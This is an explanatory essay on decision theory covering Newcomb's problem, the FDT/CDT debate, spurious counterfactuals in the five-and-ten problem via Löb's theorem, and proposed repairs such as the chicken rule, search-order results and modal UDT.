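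Schwarz denies that causal decision theory involves an impossible scenario. When a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if the agent took one box, the imagined agent's decision function returns "one box" and the predictor has made a mistake. This seems right for a predictor that errs 1% of the time. It doesn't work for a perfect predictor that runs the agent's own deterministic program, because the same program would have to return different outputs on the same input.

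Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, a paper forthcoming in *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*, explains what causal decision theorists do hold fixed. He considers a perfect predictor and an agent who has just taken both boxes. Many people can hear both of these sentences as true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got $1,000,000.
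- If you had taken one box, the prediction would still have been "both", and you would have got nothing.

Causal decision theory needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences. The theory's founders disagreed about how to analyse such sentences, but Gallow argues that all of them could accept a version stated in these terms. He is replying to Brian Hedden, who argued in 2023 that a theory based on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory and is better.

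Gallow also considers a deterministic world, where a different choice seems to require either different laws or a different past. He rejects both on the causal reading. If someone persuaded him that the laws would have been different, he would conclude that the choice causally influences the laws. So a causal decision theorist can keep the prediction fixed even when the predictor is perfect. But this depends on how they define the conditional, and a functional decision theorist can define another that lets the prediction vary. An agent can't determine from the definitions alone which conditional it should use to choose.

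### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

FDT's defenders would judge the theories by results, since FDT agents collect more money. Causal decision theorists have a standard answer, which Yudkowsky states before arguing against it. They say the predictor offers "a large monetary bribe to relinquish your rationality", like a powerful being that pays people to believe the sky is green. Being paid for that belief wouldn't show that the sky is green, and on their view getting rich by one-boxing doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

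Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a situation can reward a bad decision rule. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor that paid only the followers of this rule would make them rich, but the rule would still be bad. They think Newcomb's predictor is different because it gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. Explaining away one-boxers' success by calling them irrational assumes what the causal decision theorist has to prove.

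Schwarz accepts part of this and then asks which agents to compare. If two agents face boxes with the same contents, the one who takes both leaves with $1,000 more. If we compare everyone who enters the experiment, one-boxers do better on average, because they usually face a full box. FDT's defenders count the effect of an agent's disposition on the situations it gets into. Schwarz thinks it is sensible for an engineer to count this when designing an agent for a whole lifetime, but he doesn't accept it as the measure of a rational choice. Even an engineer might prefer CDT if the agent would live among people who punish users of FDT.

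Yudkowsky and Soares exclude punishments of that kind as unfair. They say that in a fair problem, the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. But a causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem fails this test, since the payoff also depends on the contents of a closed box, which the agent doesn't control. Calling the problem fair assumes that the prediction counts as part of the agent's behaviour. We therefore can't determine where the placeholder should go by comparing how much money agents win.

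### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz has a separate objection, which would stand even if one-boxing were right. An FDT agent that in fact returns "one box" must evaluate what would happen if FDT returned "both" on the same input. This is a counterpossible like those in the previous section, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for working out what would follow from such a mathematical falsehood.

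FDT would not work if its suppositions followed the rule that mathematicians use in proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive what follows until they reach a contradiction. Every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that FDT returned "both" would imply that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars.

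The agent could instead keep its ordinary beliefs about arithmetic and add only the false statement about its output. But those beliefs imply that the statement is false. The agent then gives probability 1 to some premises and probability 0 to a conclusion that follows from them, so its probabilities violate the laws of probability. This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares because they claim support from a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected-utility reasoning from conditions on an agent's preferences. Schwarz points out that the theorem requires suppositions that keep probabilities coherent.

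He also asks whether FDT, if it returned something else in this problem, would still return what it does in all others. If not, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether a famous unproved conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. That comparison suits an agent that doesn't yet know its output, but it suits Fiona less well because she can work out that FDT agents take one box and still has to evaluate the other option. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that her graph specifies how to imagine the other output, but FDT has no method for constructing that graph.

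### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs the falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition is not impossible, because some possible agents do choose A, whether or not they use FDT. Schwarz notes that Justin Fisher and David Gauthier have proposed theories that closely resemble FDT and judge choices by the dispositions behind them.

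We can easily try this in the world program by replacing A with a program that consists of the line "return 2", instead of asking what would happen if A returned 2. The predictor reads the new program and leaves the opaque box empty, so the payoff is $1,000. If we use "return 1" instead, the payoff is $1,000,000. Both runs are real computations, because each substituted program does return the number we say it returns.

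Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using other decision functions and then copies the best one. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the output of the agent's actual function. To make the prediction match the imagined act, they argue, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the actual function as if it behaved like the imagined one, which is again impossible.

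Whether that reply works depends on how the predictor gets its information. If the predictor studied the agent last week, it would have found different code in a different agent, so the prediction can change without our supposing anything impossible. If the predictor instead runs a stored copy of A no matter who turns up, swapping in a different agent doesn't change the prediction. An exact twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma is like the stored copy. Supposing that I am a different kind of agent doesn't make my twin different, unless I also suppose a change in whatever made us alike.

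One of Schwarz's examples shows that this can be an advantage. A man deciding whether to have children is sure that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and used FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A causal decision theorist in his place doesn't have children and lives a better life.

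The three ways of placing the change give different advice:

| What else depends on the procedure | Change the act only | Suppose a different kind of agent | Change every run of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor that studied the agent | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| A twin with the same code | Defect | Defect, unless the twin changes too | Cooperate |
| A father who faced the same choice | No children | No children | Have children |

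A reader of Schwarz's essay objected that the father must have had the same reason as the son, and the grandfather the same reason as the father, so the chain of reasons never begins. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the father's choice only probably matches the son's. That makes the story possible, but it is then less clear that father and son run the same procedure on the same input. If the father's situation differed in any way that the procedure takes into account, his choice should get its own variable.

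### Does substitution avoid the objection?

As far as the calculation goes, substitution avoids Schwarz's objection. In the six steps, the agent never supposes that A returns something it doesn't, since U(x) is an ordinary function with a value at x = 2. The conclusions about the million dollars and the round square therefore don't follow, and the agent's probabilities stay coherent. The method also resolves the question about other problems, because a call to A with a different input is a different call and stays as it is unless the agent gives it a separate placeholder.

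However, A still has to treat U(2) as the value of taking both boxes, and that step depends on which calls A replaced. Suppose A swaps steps 3 and 4, so it simplifies the world program before putting in the placeholder, and uses a reliable tool to work out what the predictor P returns. If the tool finishes, its result is that P returns 2, and line 2 becomes "predicted = 2". Now x can replace only the call in line 4. One-boxing comes out at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000, so A returns 2 and the tool's result is correct.

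Nothing in this calculation is false. The tool replaced P(A) with a number equal to it, which is harmless almost anywhere else in mathematics. Here the replacement removed one of the two places where x would have gone and cost the agent $999,000. The two firms from the start of this section differed in the same way, because one treated its rival's quantity as a constant before solving for its own.

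The rule "replace first, then simplify" plays the same role as the graph in FDT, and it is just as open to challenge. A causal decision theorist can say that the agent should enter the prediction as a fixed number because it has already been made. Someone who wants to replace the call has to explain why the agent should treat the prediction as a computation that is still open. Substitution turns Schwarz's question, "how should an agent suppose something impossible?", into the question of which parts of a description an agent should treat as depending on its procedure. The new question is clearer, and for a world program with the calls written out, it has a definite set of possible answers. It still leaves the problems of recognising copies that are written differently and of specifying what a predictor should read in place of A. For the second problem, orthonormal's "Idea 4" used stand-in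 programs.

According to the entry *causal decision theory*, most supporters of logical decision theories, the family that includes TDT and FDT, expect a finished theory to need a formal account of impossible suppositions, but some major contributors don't. Academic work on causal decision theory has a related gap, since many discussions treat the probabilities of what would happen as given, as Arbital's *Causal decision theories* points out.

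The gap in FDT is the larger of the two, though. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for the dependencies in FDT. An experimenter can give gum to half of a group and see who falls ill, but can't make a deterministic program return a different output on the same input. Running a different program only shows what that program would have earned.

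## Why is assuming a statement about one's own output different from substituting for it?

An agent could also leave its own code in the world program and reason about it. It assumes "A outputs 1", deduces a payoff, and then does the same for every other option. The "naive decision theory" that orthonormal describes at the start of *Decision Theories* works this way:

1. For each option a, look for a proof of "if A outputs a, then the payoff is u", for some number u.
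2. If there is a proof for every option, output the option with the highest u.
3. Otherwise, output a move from a Nash equilibrium.

This method has an advantage over substitution. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't have to find the call to A inside the predictor P. If it can prove that P returns whatever A returns, it can also prove "if A outputs 1, then the payoff is $1,000,000", no matter how different P's code is from A's.

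The method's weakness appears in a choice that involves no predictor. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them. *Embedded Agency* calls this the five-and-ten problem and writes it as a program:

```
U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5: return 5
```

Substitution gives U(x) = x, so the agent takes the $10. The naive agent can prove "if A outputs 5, then the payoff is 5" and "if A outputs 10, then the payoff is 10", and if it finds these proofs, it also takes the $10. But it may be able to prove other statements of the same form.

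### True statements about the bill left on the table

In formal logic, "if p, then q" normally stands for the material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false, whether or not p and q are connected.

| Statement | When A outputs 5 | When A outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| If A outputs 5, the payoff is 5 | true | true |
| If A outputs 10, the payoff is 10 | true | true |
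| If A outputs 10, the payoff is 0 | true | false |
| If A outputs 5, the payoff is 0 | false | true |

An agent that knows it will take the $5 can derive the third statement with school arithmetic, even though the statement looks absurd. It knows that A() = 5 and assumes that A() = 10, so 10 = 5. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 5 = 0, and doubling that gives 10 = 0. The world program pays 10 when A outputs 10, so the payoff is 10, which equals 0.

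This is a spurious counterfactual, meaning a statement about what an option would pay that is true only because the agent doesn't choose that option. Orthonormal shows how an agent can act on one. With the two bills, the reasoning goes:

1. Prove that A outputs 5.
2. Prove "if A outputs 5, then the payoff is 5".
3. Use line 1 to prove "if A outputs 10, then the payoff is 0".
4. Compare 5 with 0 and output 5.

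Line 4 makes line 1 true. Someone who checked the list afterwards would find no false statements. The agent never takes the $10 bill, so it never learns what taking it would have paid.

If the agent's proof method proves only truths, the agent can't be wrong about the payoff of the option it takes. It can't prove "if A outputs 5, the payoff is 0" when A outputs 5, because the statement is then false, as the last row of the table shows. It can only be wrong about the options it rejects. So the agent might also prove that it takes the $10, conclude that the $5 bill is worthless, and make the right choice for a bad reason.

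So far this shows only that taking the $5 would be consistent. It doesn't show how an agent that hasn't chosen yet could prove line 1.

### Löb's theorem

The missing step comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a string of symbols, and we can code strings as numbers, so PA can express "PA has a proof of P" as a statement about numbers. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □P.

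In plain words, if PA can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then PA can prove P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

Although we trust PA's proofs, Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove □P → P only if it can prove P. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1.

The theorem's proof uses the same kind of self-reference as quining. It starts from a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then:

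1. PA proves that if L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then P", because the two are equivalent.
2. PA proves that if L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, because PA can check proofs.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give "if L is provable, then P is provable".
4. Line 3 and □P → P give "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
5. PA can check that proof, so it proves that L is provable. By line 4, it proves P.

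For most statements P, a proof doesn't make P true, so we can't establish □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) before proving P itself. We sometimes can when P is about an agent that acts on proofs, because the agent can make P true by finding a proof of it.

### Slepnev's construction

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs could mislead an agent of this kind. Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, then built a complete example. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks a whole policy before it observes anything, but there is only one decision here, so the difference doesn't matter. With line numbers added, the example looks like this:

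```
1   U():
2       if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
3       return 10
4   A(proof):
5       if proof is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
6           "A(Q()) == a implies U() == u, and
7            A(Q()) != a implies U() <= u":
8           return a
9       otherwise, choose in some other way
10  Q():
11      go through all possible proofs in order
12      return the first one that proves X

X:  "A(Q()) == 1 implies U() == 5, and
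     A(Q()) != 1 implies U() <= 5"
```

Lines 1 to 3 are the world program. Output 1 means taking the $5 bill, and any other output means taking the $10.

Lines 4 to 9 define the agent, which seems careful. It receives a proof, checks every step, and follows the proof only if the conclusion is that some option a yields u and no other output yields more.

The proof-finder in lines 10 to 12 looks for a proof of X, which has the form A accepts, with a = 1 and u = 5. The statements refer to the proof by the name Q() because a proof can't be long enough to contain a full copy of itself. Quining allows X and Q to mention each other.

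To see why X is provable, suppose a proof of X exists. Q goes through all proofs in order, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it. A checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1. U then returns 5 at line 2, so the first half of X is true. The second half begins "A(Q()) != 1 implies", and A returned 1, so that half is true whatever follows. So if X is provable, X is true.

This argument relies only on the code, so it can be formalized in PA, and PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. So the proof exists, Q finds it, and A takes the $5.

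X is true and its proof is valid, although one commenter wondered whether the proof system could prove falsehoods before withdrawing the comment. A's mistake is to treat the second half of X as evidence that the $10 bill is worth at most $5, when it is true only because A leaves that bill on the table.

The same construction works for any other option if we put that option and its payoff into X. So cousin_it concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent do anything. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov traces the danger to the fact that Q rejects every natural proof and accepts only a spurious one, and that A acts on what Q finds. A normal proof-finder would accept either kind of proof.

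Löb's theorem applies only because of what A does with a proof. In *issue with the 5 10 problem*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader doubted this step, and a reply distinguished proving that an agent does something from the agent's doing it. An agent's code could make it take the $10 whenever it proves that it takes the $5. The argument above would then fail, and some attempts to repair these agents start from that idea.

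### How it can happen by accident

Nobody would choose Q as a proof-finder, but cousin_it points out that a reasonable design could have the same effect. Suppose we add a long calculation to line 3, before the program returns 10. The natural proof that the $10 bill is better must now work through the whole calculation. The misleading proof doesn't need line 3, so it stays about as long as before and can be much shorter than the natural one. A proof-finder that starts with the options that seem likely to have short proofs might then find the misleading proof first.

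*Embedded Agency* has an example with no separate proof-finder. Its agent, A, searches for a proof that taking the $5 bill leads to a payoff of x and taking the $10 bill to a payoff of y, with x greater than y. If A finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One statement of this form, P, is "if A outputs 5, the payoff is 5, and if A outputs 10, the payoff is 0". A proof of P would lead A to take the $5, which would make P true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so A takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though the $10 is worth more.

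As *Embedded Agency* acknowledges, that agent is biased because a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A more even-handed agent would accept a proof in favour of either bill and try short proofs first. It would take the $10 in this simple world, where the natural proof is a few lines long. But in a more complicated world, the natural proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly grows. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a game in which his test fails.

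Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, analysed an agent closer to the naive one, with an idealised tool that correctly reports whether any statement is provable in PA. For each bill, the agent tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first u for which "if A takes this bill, the payoff is u" is provable. It then takes the bill with the higher u, or the $10 if the two are equal.

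Suppose the agent A tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If it were provable that A doesn't take the $10, then "if A takes the $10, the payoff is 0" would be provable too. A would then write down 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, so a proof that A doesn't take the $10 would lead A not to take it. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and A takes the $5.

Benson-Tilsen proves a general result that gives the agent's choice for any order. If the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the result is:

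| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | A takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

The order in which an agent checks possible payoffs shouldn't affect which bill it takes. In the first row, the agent even gets the $10 partly by concluding that the $5 bill pays nothing.

This agent goes wrong without any tampering, because it knows its own search order and can therefore infer "A will keep this number" from "there is a proof". If it could make that inference without knowing the order, the same argument would prove both that it takes the $5 and that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

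### Why the agent can't just avoid predicting itself

The naive agent got into trouble by proving "A outputs 5". Orthonormal considers forbidding the agent to derive any statement of that form, but rejects this because the agent can refer to itself indirectly. If program B is a copy of A with all the variables renamed, then "B outputs 5" is just as harmful as "A outputs 5", and the ban doesn't cover it.

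Even a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic can be equivalent to one about A's output, because we can code programs and proofs as numbers. The agent could derive such a statement and get spurious counterfactuals from it without referring to A by name. The designer can't extend the ban to every such statement, because no program can recognise all the ways of encoding A.

Another patch has the agent prove only statements such as "if A outputs a, then the opponent outputs b" and look up the payoffs in a table it is given. The five-and-ten problem has no opponent, so the agent reads 5 and 10 from the table and takes the $10. Orthonormal couldn't see how an opponent in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma could exploit an agent like this.

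In Newcomb's problem, an agent A that takes both boxes may be able to prove "if A takes one box, the prediction is 'both boxes'". The statement is true because A doesn't take one box. Two-boxing pays more under that prediction, so A takes both. An agent can defect against its own copy for the same reason.

### gRR's malicious game

In the examples so far, the fault was in the proof-finder or the order of the search. Orthonormal asked in the comments on Slepnev's post whether someone could write a *game* that misleads an agent with a well-behaved proof-finder, one that goes through proofs by length and acts on the first suitable one. cousin_it didn't know. After several attempts that had gaps, a commenter called gRR proposed a world program that works like this:

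```
U():
    search, up to a very large limit, for a proof that A() == 1
    if there is one: return 5 if A() == 1, otherwise return 0
    if A() == 2: return 10
    return 0
```

The agent searches for proofs in PA. The game searches in a slightly stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

The program "return 2" earns 10 here because the game can't prove that it returns 1. But if the game proves that A outputs 1, an output of 2 would pay 0. A can then check the game's proof and show that 1 is its best option. So a proof that A outputs 1 would lead A to output 1, and gRR concludes from Löb's theorem that such a proof exists. A would then earn 5 even though its own proof-finder is sound.

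Orthonormal's series cites this as proved, but cousin_it had questioned one step, and gRR never answered in the thread. The step wrongly assumes that if output 1 pays strictly more than any other, no statement of the kind A accepts can hold for another output. If A outputs 1 and earns 5, then "if A outputs 2, the payoff is 5, and otherwise it is at most 5" is also true, because A doesn't output 2. gRR's argument overlooks the same kind of vacuously true statement that misleads the naive agent. It therefore doesn't establish the conclusion, though a different proof might.

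### What substitution does instead

Let U[a] be the program we get by replacing every call to A in U with a. In the five-and-ten problem, U[10] returns 10. This holds whatever A outputs, because U[10] no longer contains A. The naive agent's statement, "if A() = 10, then U() = u", is about the original program U, and its premise, A() = 10, may be false.

A statement about substituting for A's output implies the corresponding statement about assuming that output. If A() = a, then U() = U[a], because replacing a call with the value it returns changes nothing. So U[10] = 10 implies "if A() = 10, then U() = 10". The reverse inference is valid only if A outputs 10, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" by itself gives us no reason to believe that U[10] = 0.

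This difference also blocks the use of Löb's theorem. Suppose the agent A had a proof of "U[10] = 0". A would take the $5, but that wouldn't make U[10] equal 0, because A's actions don't affect a program that doesn't contain A. So A can't show that a proof of this statement would make it true.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a later post, makes a similar proposal in which the agent numbers its decisions. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that immediately takes that action at this particular decision and otherwise behaves as before. It picks the action whose copy it can prove does best. Benson-Tilsen likewise observes that an agent could reason about each possible policy instead of about its own output, and would then value its options correctly as long as the payoff depends only on what the agent does. The paper studies the riskier method, reasoning about one's own output,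 because it is closer to how an agent would recognise its own copies by deduction.

*Embedded Agency* raises a more basic worry. When we try out different agents in a problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "with a hole for the agent", and making that division is most of the difficulty. In the five-and-ten program, the hole is easy to find because the code calls A by name. A real agent that is part of its world doesn't receive a description with its own place marked. Substitution avoids the false premise because somebody has already marked the places, whereas the naive agent tries to deduce where they are.

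### Conditioning on one's own choice

An agent that uses probabilities can make a similar mistake. To assume that it takes the $10, it conditions on that statement, averaging the payoff over only the possibilities in which the statement is true. This requires dividing by the statement's probability. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

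A little uncertainty about its own action gives the agent an answer, but the answer may be bad. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that will almost certainly choose a worse action and will choose the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our agent takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, and that the damage costs $100 to repair. Given that it takes the $10, its payoff is $10 − $100 = −$90. Given that it takes the $5, its payoff is $5, so it takes the $5 whenever it is undamaged.

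The agent's numbers are accurate, since the rare damaged agents do end up $90 worse off. But an undamaged agent that took the $10 would have $10. Substitution gives this result because replacing A's output with 10 doesn't change the chance of a cosmic ray, as A doesn't compute whether one hits. Soares and Fallenstein also recommend changing the algorithm's output instead of conditioning on it.

Uncertainty about the situation doesn't necessarily help either. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

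### Is two-way equality to blame?

A commenter on orthonormal's series agreed in 2012 that the naive agent was no good, but blamed two-way equivalence rather than substitution. Substitution goes one way, because the agent replaces A with x at the start and cannot later turn x back into A. An assumption such as A() = 10 is an equation, so the agent can use it in both directions and combine it with anything else it knows about A.

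The commenter was right that this matters. In the arithmetic near the start of this section, we got 10 = 5 by combining the assumed equation with the fact that A() = 5. With substitution, A no longer appears, so there is nothing to combine with A() = 5.

But the equation does no harm unless the agent also has a proof about what it will do and acts on whichever statement it finds first. An agent that assumes A() = 10 and only reads the world program gets the correct payoff. Removing two-way equality is enough to prevent the failure, but removing either of the other two conditions would also prevent it.

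Withholding the agent's source code also has a drawback, which commenters discussed under Slepnev's post. Dmytry recommended substitution and advised against giving the agent its own source code along with the proof. cousin_it objected that the agent must recognise statements about A to check the proofs, which seems to require knowing A's source code. Dmytry answered that Newcomb's problem already refers to the agent explicitly, since the predictor in the story predicts *you*. For less explicit cases, Dmytry suggested that the agent could use quining to recognise its own code, perhaps run a prover to find disguised copies, and then replace them all.

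Searching for disguised copies can bring back the original problem. Suppose the prover counts an expression as a copy of A whenever it can prove that the expression equals A's output. If it proves that A outputs 2 in Newcomb's problem, then the number of boxes on the table, which is also 2, counts as a copy. The agent would replace that number with x and get a meaningless payoff equation. The prover needs a stricter test, such as whether two pieces of code return the same output on every input, though no prover can settle that in every case.

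### Would an agent with limited time find such a proof?

Q searches all possible proofs in order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. One could reply that a practical agent has a deadline and would never reach the bad proof, and in the simplest cases this is reasonable. The agent in *Embedded Agency* takes the $10 if its search is too short to find that proof, and goes wrong only when it searches longer.

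The reply is weaker in complicated worlds, where a deadline may leave enough time to find the spurious proof but not the natural one. The argument also doesn't need unlimited time, since versions of Löb's theorem hold for proofs of limited length.

An agent can also receive a proof from someone else, as A does in Slepnev's example, and checking a proof is much quicker than finding one. The person who wants to mislead the agent then has to produce the proof. cousin_it tried and failed to write a version of Q that constructs the proof directly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's theorem, but thought it might still be possible. gRR posted a sketch of such a version, but nobody in the thread replied to it.

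## Can an agent that searches for proofs about itself be repaired?

An agent that searches for proofs can recognise a predictor that always returns what A returns, even one written in another programming language, which an agent that only looks for calls to A would miss. This is the reason to keep the proof search and try to remove the spurious counterfactuals that come with it.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

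Vladimir Nesov's repair sounds perverse. If the agent proves that it won't take some option, it takes that option at once. Decision theorists call this playing chicken with the universe. With the rule added, the agent A works like this:

1. For each option a, check whether PA proves "A does not output a". If PA proves this for some a, output that a immediately.
2. For each option a, find a number u such that PA proves "if A outputs a, then the payoff is u".
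3. Output the option with the highest u.

If PA proves only truths, A never acts on step 1. If PA proved "A does not output 10", A would output 10, and the proved statement would be false. So PA can't rule out any of A's options. It can't prove A's choice in advance either, because a proof that A outputs 5 would also give a proof that A doesn't output 10.

This is enough to block the misleading proofs in the five-and-ten problem. PA proves from the world program that if A outputs 10, the payoff is 10. If it also proved "if A outputs 10, the payoff is 0", the two together would prove that A doesn't output 10, and we have just ruled out such a proof. So the only payoff PA can prove for each option is the correct one. A finds 5 for the $5 bill and 10 for the $10 bill, and takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, it finds $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and takes one box.

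Our proof that A takes the $10 can't be carried out in PA, so it isn't the kind of proof that the rule was supposed to prevent. It assumes that PA proves only truths, which PA can't prove about itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it can't even prove that it is consistent. PA therefore can't prove that A won't act on step 1. This gap is harmless when the choice is between two bills on a table, but someone can write a world program that exploits it.

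The rule has other drawbacks. In step 1, A has to establish that there is no proof, and a search through all possible proofs never ends if there is nothing to find. Vladimir Slepnev's 2011 model of such an agent therefore includes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will halt. A asks the oracle whether a program that searches for the proof would ever stop. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no real program can do what the oracle does. A real agent has to stop searching at some proof length, and the world program doesn't determine what that length should be.

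Benson-Tilsen also finds it unsatisfying that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### Trying the best payoff first

Another repair changes the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen's agent keeps the first payoff it can prove for each option, and it takes the $5 bill under some orders and the $10 bill under others. Benson-Tilsen's main theorem covers any number of options and uses only two numbers for each, its true payoff and its "opening value", the payoff the agent tries first.

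Option k displaces option i if k's true payoff and k's opening value are both higher than i's opening value. Ties count in favour of whichever option is later on A's list. An option is safe if it displaces every better option and no worse option displaces it. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe option and that A takes it. If the opening values are 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, the $5 bill displaces the $10 bill, because its true payoff and opening value are both 5. The $5 bill is therefore the safe option, and A takes it even though the $10 bill is worth more.

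The theorem also shows how to choose the opening values. Suppose A always begins with a payoff higher than anything the world could pay, such as a million dollars for each bill. If PA proved that A leaves the $5 bill, it would also prove "if A takes the $5 bill, the payoff is a million", because the "if" part would be false. A would record a million for that bill, and would take some bill for which it had recorded a million. PA would then have proved that this bill pays a million, which is false. So if PA proves only truths, it has no proof that A leaves the $5 bill, and A records the true payoffs. The high opening values have the same effect as playing chicken, without a separate rule.

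According to Benson-Tilsen, no other search order guarantees the best result when the designer knows only the options and the possible payoffs. Suppose one option has the lowest opening value, and some possible payoff is higher than that value. In a world where another option actually yields this higher payoff, that option displaces the first one, and A will never take the first option, even if it would yield far more.

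This argument works only if payoffs have no upper limit. Benson-Tilsen also states the result for limited payoffs, with the highest possible payoff as every opening value, but other opening values can then work too. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, opening values of 10 for the first option and 5 for the second always lead A to a best option. The second option can't displace the first, and the first can displace the second only by paying 10, the highest possible payoff.

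Benson-Tilsen takes the results as weak evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to limit its knowledge of itself. The results apply only to worlds where the payoff depends only on A's output.

Modal UDT is a tidier agent built on the same idea. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and for each payoff it goes through its options. It takes the first option for which it can prove "if A outputs this option, the payoff is this one". If it never finds a proof, it takes a default option. The name comes from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, because one branch of that logic uses □, the symbol for "necessarily", to mean "it is provable that". With that branch, people can calculate mechanically what such an agent does.

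If the payoff provably depends only on the agent's output, we can add a true axiom to PA that lists the payoff of each option. Modal UDT, searching for proofs in this enlarged system, is then guaranteed to do as well as any agent could. But somebody has to supply the axiom, and the guarantee covers only worlds that run the agent and do not depend on what is provable about it.

An agent without an oracle can still use part of this. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* considers an agent A that searches for a limited time t for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs a, the payoff is at least u" and acts on the highest u it finds. A spurious low estimate for the $10 bill is harmless here, because the natural proof gives a higher one. A can't act on a spurious high estimate either, because the payoff would then have to be at least that high, or the proof system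 would have proved a falsehood. In Newcomb's problem, if t is long enough, A will prove that one-boxing pays at least $1,000,000. It must then receive at least that much, so it must one-box, since only one-boxing pays that amount. If t is too short for A to find the natural proof, it loses this protection.

### A world that checks what is provable

In one variation on the five-and-ten problem, the world program returns 5 if the agent outputs 2. If the agent outputs 1, it returns 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't output 1.

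```
U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA proves "A() != 1": return 0
    return 10
```

The one-line program "return 1" earns 10, because PA can't prove the false statement that this program doesn't return 1. Modal UDT using PA outputs 2 and earns 5.

To see why, let Z be the statement "if A outputs 1, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves Z, and that A outputs 1.
2. A tries the payoffs in the order 10, 5, 0. PA easily proves "if A outputs 2, the payoff is 5", so A's search never gets as far as 0.
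3. A can therefore have output 1 only because PA proved that output 1 pays 10, or that it pays 5.
4. Either statement, combined with Z, proves that A doesn't output 1.
5. So PA proves "A() != 1", and the world program pays 0.

So if Z is provable, it is true. This argument uses only the code, so PA can carry it out, and by Löb's theorem PA proves Z. If A output 1, Z would make the payoff 0. But the program gives that payoff only when PA has proved that A doesn't output 1, so PA would have proved something false. Therefore A doesn't output 1 and outputs 2 instead.

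A's conclusion about output 1 comes from the gap in the chicken rule. A judges this option by what holds in every situation PA can't rule out in which A outputs 1. In all of those situations, PA has proved that A won't output 1, and A does so anyway. We know this never happens, but PA can't prove that, so A evaluates its best option using only cases in which PA has proved something false.

The designer also gets no warning, because here modal UDT proves exactly one payoff for each option and picks the higher one. In some other problems, it can't prove any payoff for an option, and we then have no reason to expect a good choice.

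Substitution does better. If we write 1 for A everywhere, including inside the quoted statement, the second line checks whether PA proves "1 != 1". It doesn't, so U(1) = 10 and U(2) = 5. But a search for a proof of "1 != 1" would run forever, so the agent has to trust that PA is consistent to get past that line.

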